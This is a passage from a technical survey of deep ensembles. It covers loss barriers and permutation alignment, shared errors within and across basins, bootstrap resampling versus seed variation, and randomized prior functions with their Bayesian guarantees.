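Independent runs also disagreed most on distorted CIFAR-10 images, and their lead grew under distortion. These results favour separate starts as a source of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, which supports premise 2. They are not evidence for or against premise 3, because none of the ten labels is correct for the house numbers and the researchers did not count shared errors on the distorted images.

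### Loss barriers and curved paths

To find out whether two solutions lie in one basin, researchers follow the straight line between their weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and record the loss L along the way. The loss barrier is

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\frac{L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)}{2}.$$

If the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and the highest loss on the line is 1.8, the barrier is 1.5. The networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier is about zero.

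Independently trained networks usually have a large barrier between them. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci et al., 2024) trained ensembles of five ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 and took random weighted averages of the members' weights. The resulting networks were on average 72 percentage points less accurate than the members, which had 93% accuracy.

A curved path of low loss can still connect solutions on either side of a barrier, and researchers have found one for every pair they have checked. Fort and colleagues built such a path by starting from points on the straight line between two solutions and lowering the training loss from each. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path while the predictions changed, so networks joined by a low-loss path can compute different functions.

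### Reordering the hidden units

A barrier can also separate two networks that compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, each of which outputs the value it receives if that is positive and zero otherwise. In network A, the first unit receives x and its output has weight 1, while the second receives −x and its output has weight −1. The network outputs x for every input. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Listing each unit's input and output weights gives

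$$\theta_A=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad \theta_B=(-1,-1,1,1).$$

These weights point in opposite directions, and every weight is zero at the midpoint, so the network there outputs 0 for any input. The barrier between A and B is therefore high, even though they make the same prediction on every input.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most barriers are of this kind. They proposed that suitably reordering the hidden units would likely remove the barriers between solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. *REPAIR* states the conjecture for sufficiently wide networks.

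*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced ways to find such reorderings. The fastest method reorders the units in one network layer by layer to match the other's weights as closely as possible, and repeats this until no further change helps. It removed the barrier between independently trained networks on MNIST and between wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. It lowered the barrier on ImageNet by 67%, and a clear barrier remained between narrow networks.

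A ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ possible reorderings, so failing to find one that connects two networks does not refute the conjecture. Still, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found a notable barrier between convolutional networks after reordering, and evidence that training with large learning rates reaches a genuinely diverse set of solutions. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that most of the evidence concerns pairs of networks. An ensemble needs one reordering per member that connects all the members at once. Lion and colleagues tried to find such reorderings for five members. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss from averaging the members' weights fell from 72 points to 26 when they aligned each member to the first, and to 15 when they aligned all the members jointly. On CIFAR-100, the loss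 was still 41 points after joint alignment.

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions, so the disagreement that Fort and colleagues measured stands whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is right, though, the explanation changes, because many apparently separate basins are copies of one large basin that can contain different functions. In an experiment that fits this view, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different mixes of CIFAR-100 classes, aligned them and averaged their weights. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but an ensemble of the two did even better, so the aligned networks still differed in useful ways.

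### Ensembles confined to one basin

Lion and colleagues asked how good an ensemble can be if all its members lie in one basin. To build this constrained ensemble, they trained a single network partway, copied it five times, and finished training each copy with a different data order. The total computation matched that of a deep ensemble.

They also built a distilled ensemble, which requires training an ordinary deep ensemble first. Each copy learns partly from the labels and partly by imitating the output probabilities of one member of the deep ensemble. As a control, they applied the same distillation to networks trained from separate starts. The table gives accuracies for ResNet20. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

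| Ensemble | CIFAR-100, average member | CIFAR-100, ensemble | Tiny ImageNet, average member | Tiny ImageNet, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate starts | 73.44% | 78.15% | 55.36% | 62.85% |
| One basin, constrained | 73.53% | 75.92% | 55.80% | 59.83% |
| One basin, distilled | 75.33% | 77.56% | 58.69% | 62.61% |
| Separate starts, distilled | 75.20% | 78.42% | 58.65% | 63.29% |

The distilled ensemble nearly matches the ordinary deep ensemble in accuracy, though the gap is larger for vision transformers on Tiny ImageNet (42.3% against 44.1%). Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough diversity for competitive accuracy, although they could find that diversity only by using other basins.

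The averages for individual members suggest a more cautious reading. On CIFAR-100, combining the members added 4.7 points of accuracy for separate starts, 2.4 for the constrained ensemble and 2.2 for the distilled one. Distillation therefore improved the members' average accuracy without increasing the benefit of combining them. Combining members that had both separate starts and distillation still added 3.2 points. The source of the accuracy may not matter to an engineer who only wants accurate predictions, but a deference rule depends on disagreement between members. Lion and colleagues found that disagreement fell as the members became better connected.

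### Shared mistakes within a basin

Hepburn and colleagues measured shared errors directly. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained two copies of one initial network, one on each half. With suitable settings, the trained copies were linearly connected, and they formed an ensemble from networks along the line between them. They compared this ensemble with networks trained from different initializations on the same half of the data, which had loss barriers between them.

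The table shows wrong agreement, the rate at which two members give the same wrong label. The last two columns divide it by the rate at which both members are wrong. That rate is the sum of the study's wrong agreement and wrong disagreement, as the study defines them in words.

| Architecture | Wrong agreement, one basin | Wrong agreement, different starts | Joint errors with the same label, one basin | Joint errors with the same label, different starts |
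|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 19.7% | 10.5% | 81% | 56% |
| VGG, a convolutional network | 19.6% | 11.2% | 82% | 60% |
| Fully connected network | 24.5% | 18.5% | 60% | 47% |

In the two convolutional architectures, members from one basin gave the same wrong answer nearly twice as often as members from different basins. Their ensembles were also less accurate. For the ResNet, accuracy was 72.2% with members from one basin and 78.2% with members from different basins. The difference was smaller for fully connected networks, whose weights were nearly perpendicular even when no barrier separated them.

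The comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a basin. Networks on the line between two solutions are blends of the same two sets of weights, so they should resemble each other more than five separate runs in one basin would. The figures for different starts also come from only two ensembles. Still, they show that different basins reduced shared errors without making the members' mistakes independent. When two convolutional networks from different starts were both wrong, they chose the same label more than half the time, compared with 11% by chance.

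### Why runs from one checkpoint share a basin

The constrained ensemble relies on a finding from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). The test in that paper is to copy a partly trained network, train the two copies with different data orders and random image alterations, and measure the barrier between the trained networks. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard vision models become stable early in training, after which the remaining randomness no longer determines which connected region they reach. Lion and colleagues note that models can become stable within a few passes through the data.

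The size of the random disturbances matters too. Hepburn and colleagues use an estimate of the noise in SGD,

$$g=\varepsilon\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right),$$

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. With 25,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.001, raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024 lowers g from 0.78 to 0.02. When they made this change for VGG networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10, at a learning rate of 0.0001, the average barrier fell from 1.05 to zero.

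Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a new task, usually with a small learning rate. Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same learned features and receive only small random disturbances, so they tend to stay in the same basin. Some do end up in different basins, and these exceptions show how basins can relate to what networks learn.

### Basins and learned rules

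*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, each fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in data order and in the starting weights of the final layer, but they fell into two groups with loss barriers between them.

The groups behaved differently on a diagnostic test called HANS. One part contains pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it. A network that relies on shared words wrongly predicts that the second sentence follows.

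| Group | Accuracy on the ordinary task | Accuracy on the word-overlap test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger basin, 88 networks | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller basin, 12 networks | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The networks differ by half a point of accuracy on familiar data but by twenty points on the diagnostic test. Those in the larger basin seem to use some sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Networks near the centre of either basin moved further into it as training continued on a related task, so longer training would not have merged the basins. Reordering hidden units did not connect them either.

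The members of an ensemble may all come from one basin. If each run has a 12% chance of reaching the smaller basin, about 53% of five-member ensembles come entirely from the larger one. Members from different basins can also share errors. A typical network from the larger basin is wrong on 69.9% of the word-overlap examples and a typical one from the smaller basin on 90.4%, so both must be wrong on at least 60.3% of them. Because the test has only two labels, they give the same wrong answer on those examples.

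The pattern does not hold for every task or model. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 BERT networks fell outside the main basin. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) make the link between basins and rules more precise in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both maintain their performance under the same changes to the input, such as changing the background but keeping the object's shape. They conjecture that if two networks have no linear connection, even after reordering their neurons, they are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

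In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images at a position that revealed the label. Networks trained with and without the box used different cues. Curved low-loss paths connected these networks, but straight ones did not, even after reordering their neurons. If the conjecture holds, networks that learn the same rule should be linearly connected after reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues connected image classifiers this way, as we would expect if separate runs usually learn the same rule, which simplicity bias suggests.

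Fine-tuning often left the original rule in place. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images of which 60% had the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes, where it reached 75.7% accuracy. When they kept the box but swapped in a picture from another class, the network still predicted the box's label 83.4% of the time. Adding a training penalty that forced a barrier between the old and new weights, along with a term that encouraged the network to ignore the box, cut this to 8.8%, about the level of guessing, with 74.1% accuracy on images without boxes. If the members of an ensemble were made by ordinary fine-tuning of such a network, they could all still rely on the box.

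Two networks can share a basin and still follow different rules, so the converse of the conjecture fails, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-feature example, the weights (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data exactly, as does every point on the line between them, so the barrier on the training data is zero. But the first network uses only the first feature and the second uses only the second, so on the input (3, −1) they predict 1 and −1.

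Disagreement on test data also doesn't show that members use different rules. Hidayat's networks had different seeds but shared a blind spot when the misleading backgrounds were easy to learn. Members like these could still disagree about hard or badly drawn digits on an ordinary test set. Neither a loss barrier nor a disagreement rate on familiar images can establish whether members use different rules, so an engineer has to change the suspected cue and see whether the members' answers change with it, as Lubana and colleagues did with the box.

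## Resampling the data compared with changing the random seed

Fort and colleagues found that ensemble members that start from different random weights usually reach different modes. These members still share many errors, and one reason may be that they all train on the same examples. An older method gives each member a different sample of the data. In deep networks this usually lowers accuracy, but it captures a kind of uncertainty that changing the random seed does not.

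### The bootstrap and decision trees

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how much a result would change if someone collected the data again. It draws N examples at random from a dataset of N, putting each one back before the next draw, so some examples appear several times in the resample and others not at all. Repeating the analysis on many resamples gives a spread of results that approximates the spread across newly collected datasets. Bagging trains each member of an ensemble on its own resample.

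Bagging suits unstable learners, whose output changes a lot when the data change a little. Decision trees are the standard example. A tree first splits the examples on the feature that best separates the labels, then splits each group again. If two features are almost equally good, losing a few examples can change the first split and therefore every split below it. A tree-growing algorithm with no randomness of its own returns the same tree whenever it gets the same data, so an ensemble of such trees needs another source of variation, such as resampling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite work showing that trees do not need resampling if the choice of features at each split is random enough.

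The cost of resampling is lost data. One draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, and all N draws miss it with probability $(1-1/N)^N$. The expected share of distinct examples in a resample is therefore

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N\;\to\;1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63.2\%.$$

The share is already 65.1% at N = 10. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a resample contains about 31,600 distinct images.

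### What resampling does to accuracy and shared errors

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compared three kinds of ensemble. In the first, members started from different weights and trained on the full dataset. In the second, they started from the same weights and trained on different resamples of the data. The third varied both. The CIFAR ensembles had four members and the ImageNet ensembles five. The last two columns of the table give the share of test images that every member got wrong.

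| Data and network | One network | Different starts | Resamples | Both | All wrong, different starts | All wrong, resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

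Different random seeds gave the most accurate ensemble every time, and in the last row the resampled ensemble did worse than a single network. Resampling added some diversity on CIFAR-10. The resampled members were individually less accurate than those trained from different seeds, but they were no more likely to all misclassify the same image, so their errors must have overlapped less than their error rates alone would suggest. However, the reduced overlap only offset the extra errors. In the other three rows, resampling left more images that no member classified correctly.

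A resample lacks some of the original dataset's examples and repeats others. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did with resampling, which suggests that the missing examples are the main cause.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the same explanation for their own poor results with bagging. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) then tested whether lost data fully explained such results. They found that bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler ones after adjusting for the share of distinct examples. Missing data can still explain why bagged networks do worse, but their result suggests that making up for it would not make bagged networks better than simpler ensembles.

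Larger networks show the same pattern. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, found that bagging lowered accuracy in all seven of their settings. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.1%. On retinal photographs, it fell from 91.1% to 89.4%, about the level of the best single network. The smallest drop, from 87.2% to 86.9%, was on film reviews, where the ordinary members also trained on less data because the researchers held out a fifth of it to decide when to stop training.

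Training ensemble members on different data can reduce shared errors if each member still gets as much data. In CIFAR-10 tests by Jiang and colleagues, every network trained on the same number of images. For pairs with different starting weights, their results imply that the rate at which both networks were wrong, plus the rate at which both gave the same wrong answer, was 36.7% when they trained on the same images and 32.4% when they trained on different ones. This approach requires additional examples, though, and an engineer who has them could instead train every member on all of them.

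### The parts of a random seed

"Changing the seed" usually changes several things at once. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and data augmentation (random alterations to each example, such as cropping an image). Some low-level software operations also give slightly different results each time they run, even with the same seed. In one test, the results of a single operation differed by 0.003%.

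*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured the separate effects of starting weights, data order and augmentation by fixing two of the three seeds and varying the third, with 4,000 training runs per condition. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158% when only the starting weights varied and 0.160% when all three varied. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that each source has a similar effect and that the effects do not add. If so, the small difference between the two standard deviations does not imply that data order and augmentation have little effect on their own.

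The likely reason is that training magnifies small differences, so the source of those differences matters little. When the researchers slightly changed one starting weight and nothing else, pairs of networks from short training runs disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions.

Variation between training runs is hard to remove. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) measured how many predictions change from one run to the next. In the model tested, fixing the data order alone did not reduce the changes, but fixing both the order and the starting weights did. Even with every controllable source of randomness fixed, runs on a graphics processor had different weights within 100 steps, and many predictions still changed. If an ensemble's members already have different starting weights, varying the data order as well should therefore add little diversity.

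### Two effects of the starting weights

The starting weights themselves affect a member in two ways, which Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, managed to separate. Their analysis begins with very wide networks, which training changes in an almost linear way. After training on examples $(x_i, y_i)$, such a network predicts

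$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i q_i(x)\,\big(y_i-f_0(x_i)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the function the untrained network computes. The bracket is the correction training has to make on example i, and $q_i(x)$ is how much of that correction carries over to the new input x. Both $f_0$ and $q_i$ depend on the starting weights. In the two-feature example, $q_i$ is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from $f_0$. In wide networks, the variance due to $q_i$ shrinks as one over the width.

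Kobayashi and colleagues built ensembles that each had only one kind of variation. To keep only the variation in carry-over, they subtracted $f_0$ from each trained network. To keep only the variation in $f_0$, they trained every member from identical weights and used a second, untrained network to supply a different starting function for each member. The table shows how well the variance of the members' predictions separated familiar from unfamiliar images (AUROC) after training on 1,000 examples.

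| What varies between members | MNIST digits and clothing | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | CIFAR-10 and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Carry-over only | 0.937 | 0.562 | 0.691 |
| Starting function only | 0.978 | 0.509 | 0.758 |

No version was best in every test. The starting function improved detection of scenes but slightly worsened detection of house numbers, where every version was close to guessing. With a wide ResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10, the ensemble that varied only in carry-over did better on most unfamiliar collections, although the researchers used a lenient threshold (p < 0.2) for highlighting improvements. So how well disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs depends partly on random initialization, which is unrelated to the data. Random data order seemed to matter less. With 1,000 examples, the researchers found no significant difference between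 ordinary stochastic training and training on the whole dataset at every step.

### Uncertainty from a finite, noisy sample

A very small model shows why resampling can help. Suppose the model estimates the rate of an event from ten observations, seven of them positive. It returns 0.7 whatever the seed, so members that differ only in seed never disagree. Yet another ten observations might easily have given 0.5 or 0.9. Estimates from resamples reflect this uncertainty, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}$, or about 0.14. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about linear regression with a single best solution, where every seed leads to the same weights.

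Deep networks have many solutions, so their seeds do produce disagreement. But all the members fit the same noise in the training data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write each member's error as a part due to the data, which all members share, plus a part due to its own training run. The variance of the average of M members is then

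$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{M}.$$

When members share training data and differ only in their seeds, the earlier variance formula applies with an error correlation of $\rho=\sigma^2_{\text{data}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\sigma^2_{\text{seed}})$. In a simulation based on the strength of concrete, the estimated variances are 6.02 from the data and 6.45 from the seed, so ρ is about 0.48. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size can reduce variance no more than about 2.1 independent members would. The members' disagreement reflects only the seed variance.

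Their method, bootstrapped deep ensembles, estimates the missing part without taking examples away from any member:

1. Train an ordinary ensemble of five networks that each predict a mean and a variance, and save a copy of each after 70% of its training.
2. For each network, simulate new training targets by adding random noise to its own predictions, with the variance it predicts.
3. Repeat the last 30% of training from the saved copy, using the new targets.

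The change in a network's predictions shows how sensitive they are to noise in the targets. Starting from a copy saved late in training keeps the network near the same solution, so little of the change should come from the random seed. The original networks still make the predictions, so accuracy is unaffected, but training takes 30% more compute.

Sluijterman and colleagues used eight simulations built from real datasets to test whether 80% confidence intervals contained the true value 80% of the time. In seven of the simulations, their method's intervals came closer to that target than those of an ordinary deep ensemble. In the simulation based on the concrete dataset, their method's typical gap between actual and intended coverage was 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for the deep ensemble and 57 for ordinary bootstrapping. Ordinary bootstrapping also often increased prediction error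 by about 20%.

The method cannot reveal an error that the members share for other reasons, because it simulates targets around each network's own predictions. Where a network is wrong, the new targets are centred on the wrong value. The researchers found a large bias of this kind at some inputs and advise against using the intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Changing only the seed leaves out the variance due to the training data, and the size of that variance differs between studies. On a protein dataset, Sluijterman and colleagues found that noise in the targets caused most of the variance when there were fewer than 5,000 training examples. Jain and Bates found that the data had a smaller effect in classification. They made several resamples of each dataset by giving each example a random weight instead of dropping examples, then trained several networks with different seeds on each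 resample. Disagreement between networks trained on the same resample measures the effect of the seed, and disagreement between the averages for different resamples measures the effect of the data.

The data part was 0.21 times the seed part on CIFAR-10, 0.42 times on news articles, 0.50 times on ImageNet and 0.55 times on photographs of skin lesions. The skin dataset had only 900 training images, so size alone does not explain the contrast with the protein data. Noisier targets may be part of the reason. An ordinary deep ensemble's disagreement was 83% to 94% of the seed part, so it captured most of what the full bootstrap measured on these tasks.

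Jain and Bates also prove that, with enough data, the full bootstrap measures epistemic uncertainty correctly. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the data determine a single set of weights. This assumption fails when two rules fit the training data equally well, which is how a shared shortcut arises.

### Why accuracy can understate the benefit

Most of the evidence against bagging concerns accuracy on one input at a time. Dwaracherla and colleagues object that scoring inputs separately can hide differences in how members disagree, and that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and data with little noise. For a single image, two members that predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 have the same averaged prediction as two that both predict 0.5/0.5. But if two new images are of the same kind and each member makes the same prediction for both, the first pair of members gives a probability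 of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 that both images have the first label, while the second pair gives 0.25. Scoring predictions for several inputs together therefore tests whether an ensemble's disagreement is realistic.

Resampling improved joint predictions when labels were noisier for some inputs than for others. In five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, Dwaracherla and colleagues relabelled 25% of the training images as one of the other five classes. Ensembles whose members each trained on a random 75% or 90% of the examples made better joint predictions than an ordinary ensemble, and the 90% version also did better on single images. With the original labels, resampling gave no advantage over well-tuned ensembles without it, and training each member on only half the examples made performance worse.

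### Alternatives that the data never suggest

Resampling can change how often each training example appears, but it adds no new examples. In the two-feature case, every resample contains only inputs of the form (3s, s). Members that start from zero weights therefore all still predict 0.8 for the input (3, −1), where the right answer is −1.

If the training set contains one copy of (3, −1) with its correct label, about 37% of resamples leave it out. Members trained on those resamples still predict 0.8, while the rest learn the correct rule and predict −1. The members disagree only because some were not trained on an example that would have corrected them. This disagreement is useful if the label might be wrong, but otherwise leaving out the example just makes the ensemble less accurate.

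In the extreme case, every label is zero and resampling produces no diversity. If none of ten patients has a side effect, every resample contains ten zeros and every member estimates a rate of zero. Yet a treatment that harms 20% of patients would harm none of the ten about 11% of the time. Changing the seed does not help either, because every member fits the same zeros. The possibility of a higher rate has to come from outside the data, which is the purpose of randomized prior functions.

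## Randomized prior functions and what they guarantee

A randomized prior function is a fixed, untrained random network whose output is added to that of an ensemble member. It makes members differ in a way that doesn't depend on the training data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, every resample of its data also contains no rewards, so a bootstrapped ensemble may predict zero everywhere and give the agent no reason to explore.

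### The algorithm

Osband and colleagues build each member k in four steps:

1. Draw random starting weights for a trainable network $f_k$ in the usual way.
2. Make a noisy copy of the training data, by adding random noise to the labels or by bootstrapping.
3. Draw a second random network $p_k$, the prior function, and freeze its weights.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum of the two networks fits the noisy copy.

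The member's prediction on any input is

$$g_k(x)=f_k(x)+\beta\,p_k(x),$$

where the number β sets the size of the prior. Suppose that β is 1 and $p_k$ outputs 0.7 on a training input with the label 0. Then $f_k$ has to learn −0.7 there. Another member with a different prior learns a different correction, and both end up predicting about 0. Far from the training data, nothing forces $f_k$ to cancel $p_k$, so the sums can differ.

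### Exact Bayesian samples in a linear model

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. Osband and colleagues prove that in one simple case their method draws exact samples from the posterior.

The model is linear, with prediction $x^\top w$. The labels contain Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and the prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². To make one member, add fresh noise of variance σ² to each label $y_i$ to get $\tilde y_i$, draw weights $\tilde w$ from the prior, and find the w that minimizes

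$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-x_i^\top w\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w-\tilde w\rVert^2.$$

By the lemma, this $w$ is a random draw from the posterior. Substituting $w=\tilde w+v$ turns the recipe into the four-step algorithm, because $x^\top\tilde w$ is the frozen prior function and $v$ holds the trainable weights, with a penalty on their size.

For the proof, let the rows of X be the training inputs. Setting the gradient to zero gives

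$$w=A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top\tilde y}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\tilde w}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad A=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\tau^2}.$$

This is a linear combination of Gaussian variables, so w is Gaussian, and it only remains to check its mean and covariance. The added noise and the prior draw both average zero, so the mean is $A^{-1}X^\top y/\sigma^2$, which is the posterior mean. The noise contributes $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ to the covariance of the bracket and the prior draw contributes $I/\tau^2$. These add up to A, so the covariance of w is

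$$A^{-1}A\,A^{-1}=A^{-1},$$

which is the posterior covariance.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) credits Matthews and colleagues (2017) with the version for noise-free labels, where gradient descent starting from weights drawn from the prior already gives posterior samples. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes such a sample explicitly as a prior draw plus a correction. Osband and colleagues regard their linear results as sanity checks and do not claim that they guarantee the method works for deep networks.

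### When every label is zero

The lemma shows how members can disagree even when the data don't vary. Suppose ten measurements of one quantity are all zero, and σ and τ are both 1. Each member's estimate is the sum of ten noisy labels and one prior draw, divided by 11. Its variance is (10 + 1)/121, so its standard deviation is 0.30.

For another patient just like the first ten, ten elevenths of this variance comes from the noise added to the labels, and the rest comes from the prior draw. If bootstrapping replaces the added noise, as it does in the agents that Osband and colleagues trained, only the prior draw remains and the standard deviation falls to 0.09. If there is also no penalty on the trainable weights, every member fits the zeros exactly, so they all agree.

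The prior function matters more for inputs unlike the training data. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with eleven evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, all labeled zero except the rightmost. An ordinary ensemble of small networks showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble was very uncertain to the right of the data, because some resamples omit the nonzero label, but almost certain that the output was zero to the left. With prior functions, each trainable network learns to cancel its own prior at the ten zeros, but the labels do not determine the sum of the two functions to the left of the data.

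### The two-feature example with a prior

In the two-feature example, members train on inputs (3s, s) with label s, and the right answer for the conflicting input (3, −1) is −1. Each member has a linear prior function whose two weights are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1, and its trainable weights start at zero. Training moves the trainable weights only along (3, 1), until the sum of the prior and trainable functions fits the labels. The table shows two members.

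| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weights | (0.5, −1.2) | (−0.5, 1.2) |
| Prior's output for (3, 1) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Trained weights | (0.21, 0.07) | (0.39, 0.13) |
| Combined weights | (0.71, −1.13) | (−0.11, 1.33) |
| Prediction for (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction for (3, −1) | 3.26 | −1.66 |

Both members fit the training data, but they give opposite signs for the conflicting input. Across all possible members, the predictions for that input have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.9, so about 34% of members predict a negative value, which is the right sign. With starting weights of scale 0.1 and no prior function, only about one member in 80,000 predicted a negative value.

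These figures match those of an ensemble without prior functions whose starting weights have scale 1. In a linear model the two methods are identical, because adding a frozen $\tilde w$ to trainable weights that start at zero gives the same function as starting the trainable weights at $\tilde w$, and gradient descent changes both in the same way. This corresponds to α = τ in Young's formula, where disagreement has the right size.

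In a deep network, the scale of the starting weights affects both the network's initial outputs and how it trains. In a network with ten layers of ReLU units and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. It also changes the gradients, and engineers choose starting weights largely to keep gradients at a workable size. Osband and colleagues suggest that a separate prior function helps because the starting weights no longer have to set the prior as well as suit training. An engineer can multiply the frozen network's output by any β without changing the trainable network's starting weights. They also argue that it is easier to impose prior beliefs on a network's few outputs than on its millions of weights.

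### Very wide networks

The lemma requires a model that is linear in its weights, and very wide networks are nearly linear in theirs during training. As in the analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, such a network predicts its starting function plus the corrections made on the training examples, with $q_i(x)$ setting how much of correction i carries over to x. For the trained network to be a posterior sample, this carry-over has to match how the random starting function's values covary across inputs. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why the two don't match in an ordinary deep ensemble. An infinitely wide network is described by two kernels, which are functions of a pair of inputs. K(x, x′) is the covariance of the starting function's values at x and x′. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step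 on x′ changes the prediction at x, and so determines the carry-over. K equals only the part of Θ that comes from the network's last layer, so the starting function lacks the variance corresponding to the earlier layers.

He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member to supply it. They compute how the starting network's output would change if its weights moved slightly, then combine these rates of change with random weights for every layer except the last. The result has covariance Θ − K and is independent of the starting function, so the two together have covariance Θ. If members then train to convergence on squared error, each is a sample from a Bayesian posterior. With X standing for the set of training inputs, the variance of their predictions is

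$$\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

He et al. prove that, at infinite width, these ensembles make more conservative predictions than ordinary deep ensembles. The ordinary random networks that Osband et al. add do not in general have covariance Θ − K, so ensembles that use them lack this exact guarantee.

### Fixed random networks as novelty detectors

A fixed random network can also detect unfamiliar inputs without an ensemble. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) freeze a random target network and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce its outputs on inputs that an agent has encountered. The predictor should be more accurate on inputs similar to these than on others, so they use its squared error as a measure of novelty. The agent receives this error as an extra reward, which encourages it to visit new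 situations.

In a small test, predictors were trained on a fixed number of images, a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of high prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a predictor that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what happens next can get stuck watching television static, because it never becomes predictable. Using a fixed network as the target removes the second cause, since it always gives the same output for the same input. Using a predictor that can represent the target removes the third, but training can still fail to find the best predictor.

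The method is closely related to randomized priors. If every label is zero, $f_k$ has to learn $-p_k$, which amounts to copying a random network with the sign flipped. On a new input, the sum $f_k + p_k$ is the copying error. Burda and colleagues therefore interpret this error as an ensemble's uncertainty in predicting zero everywhere, with each output of the target network acting as one member's prior.

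### Why the error does not understate uncertainty

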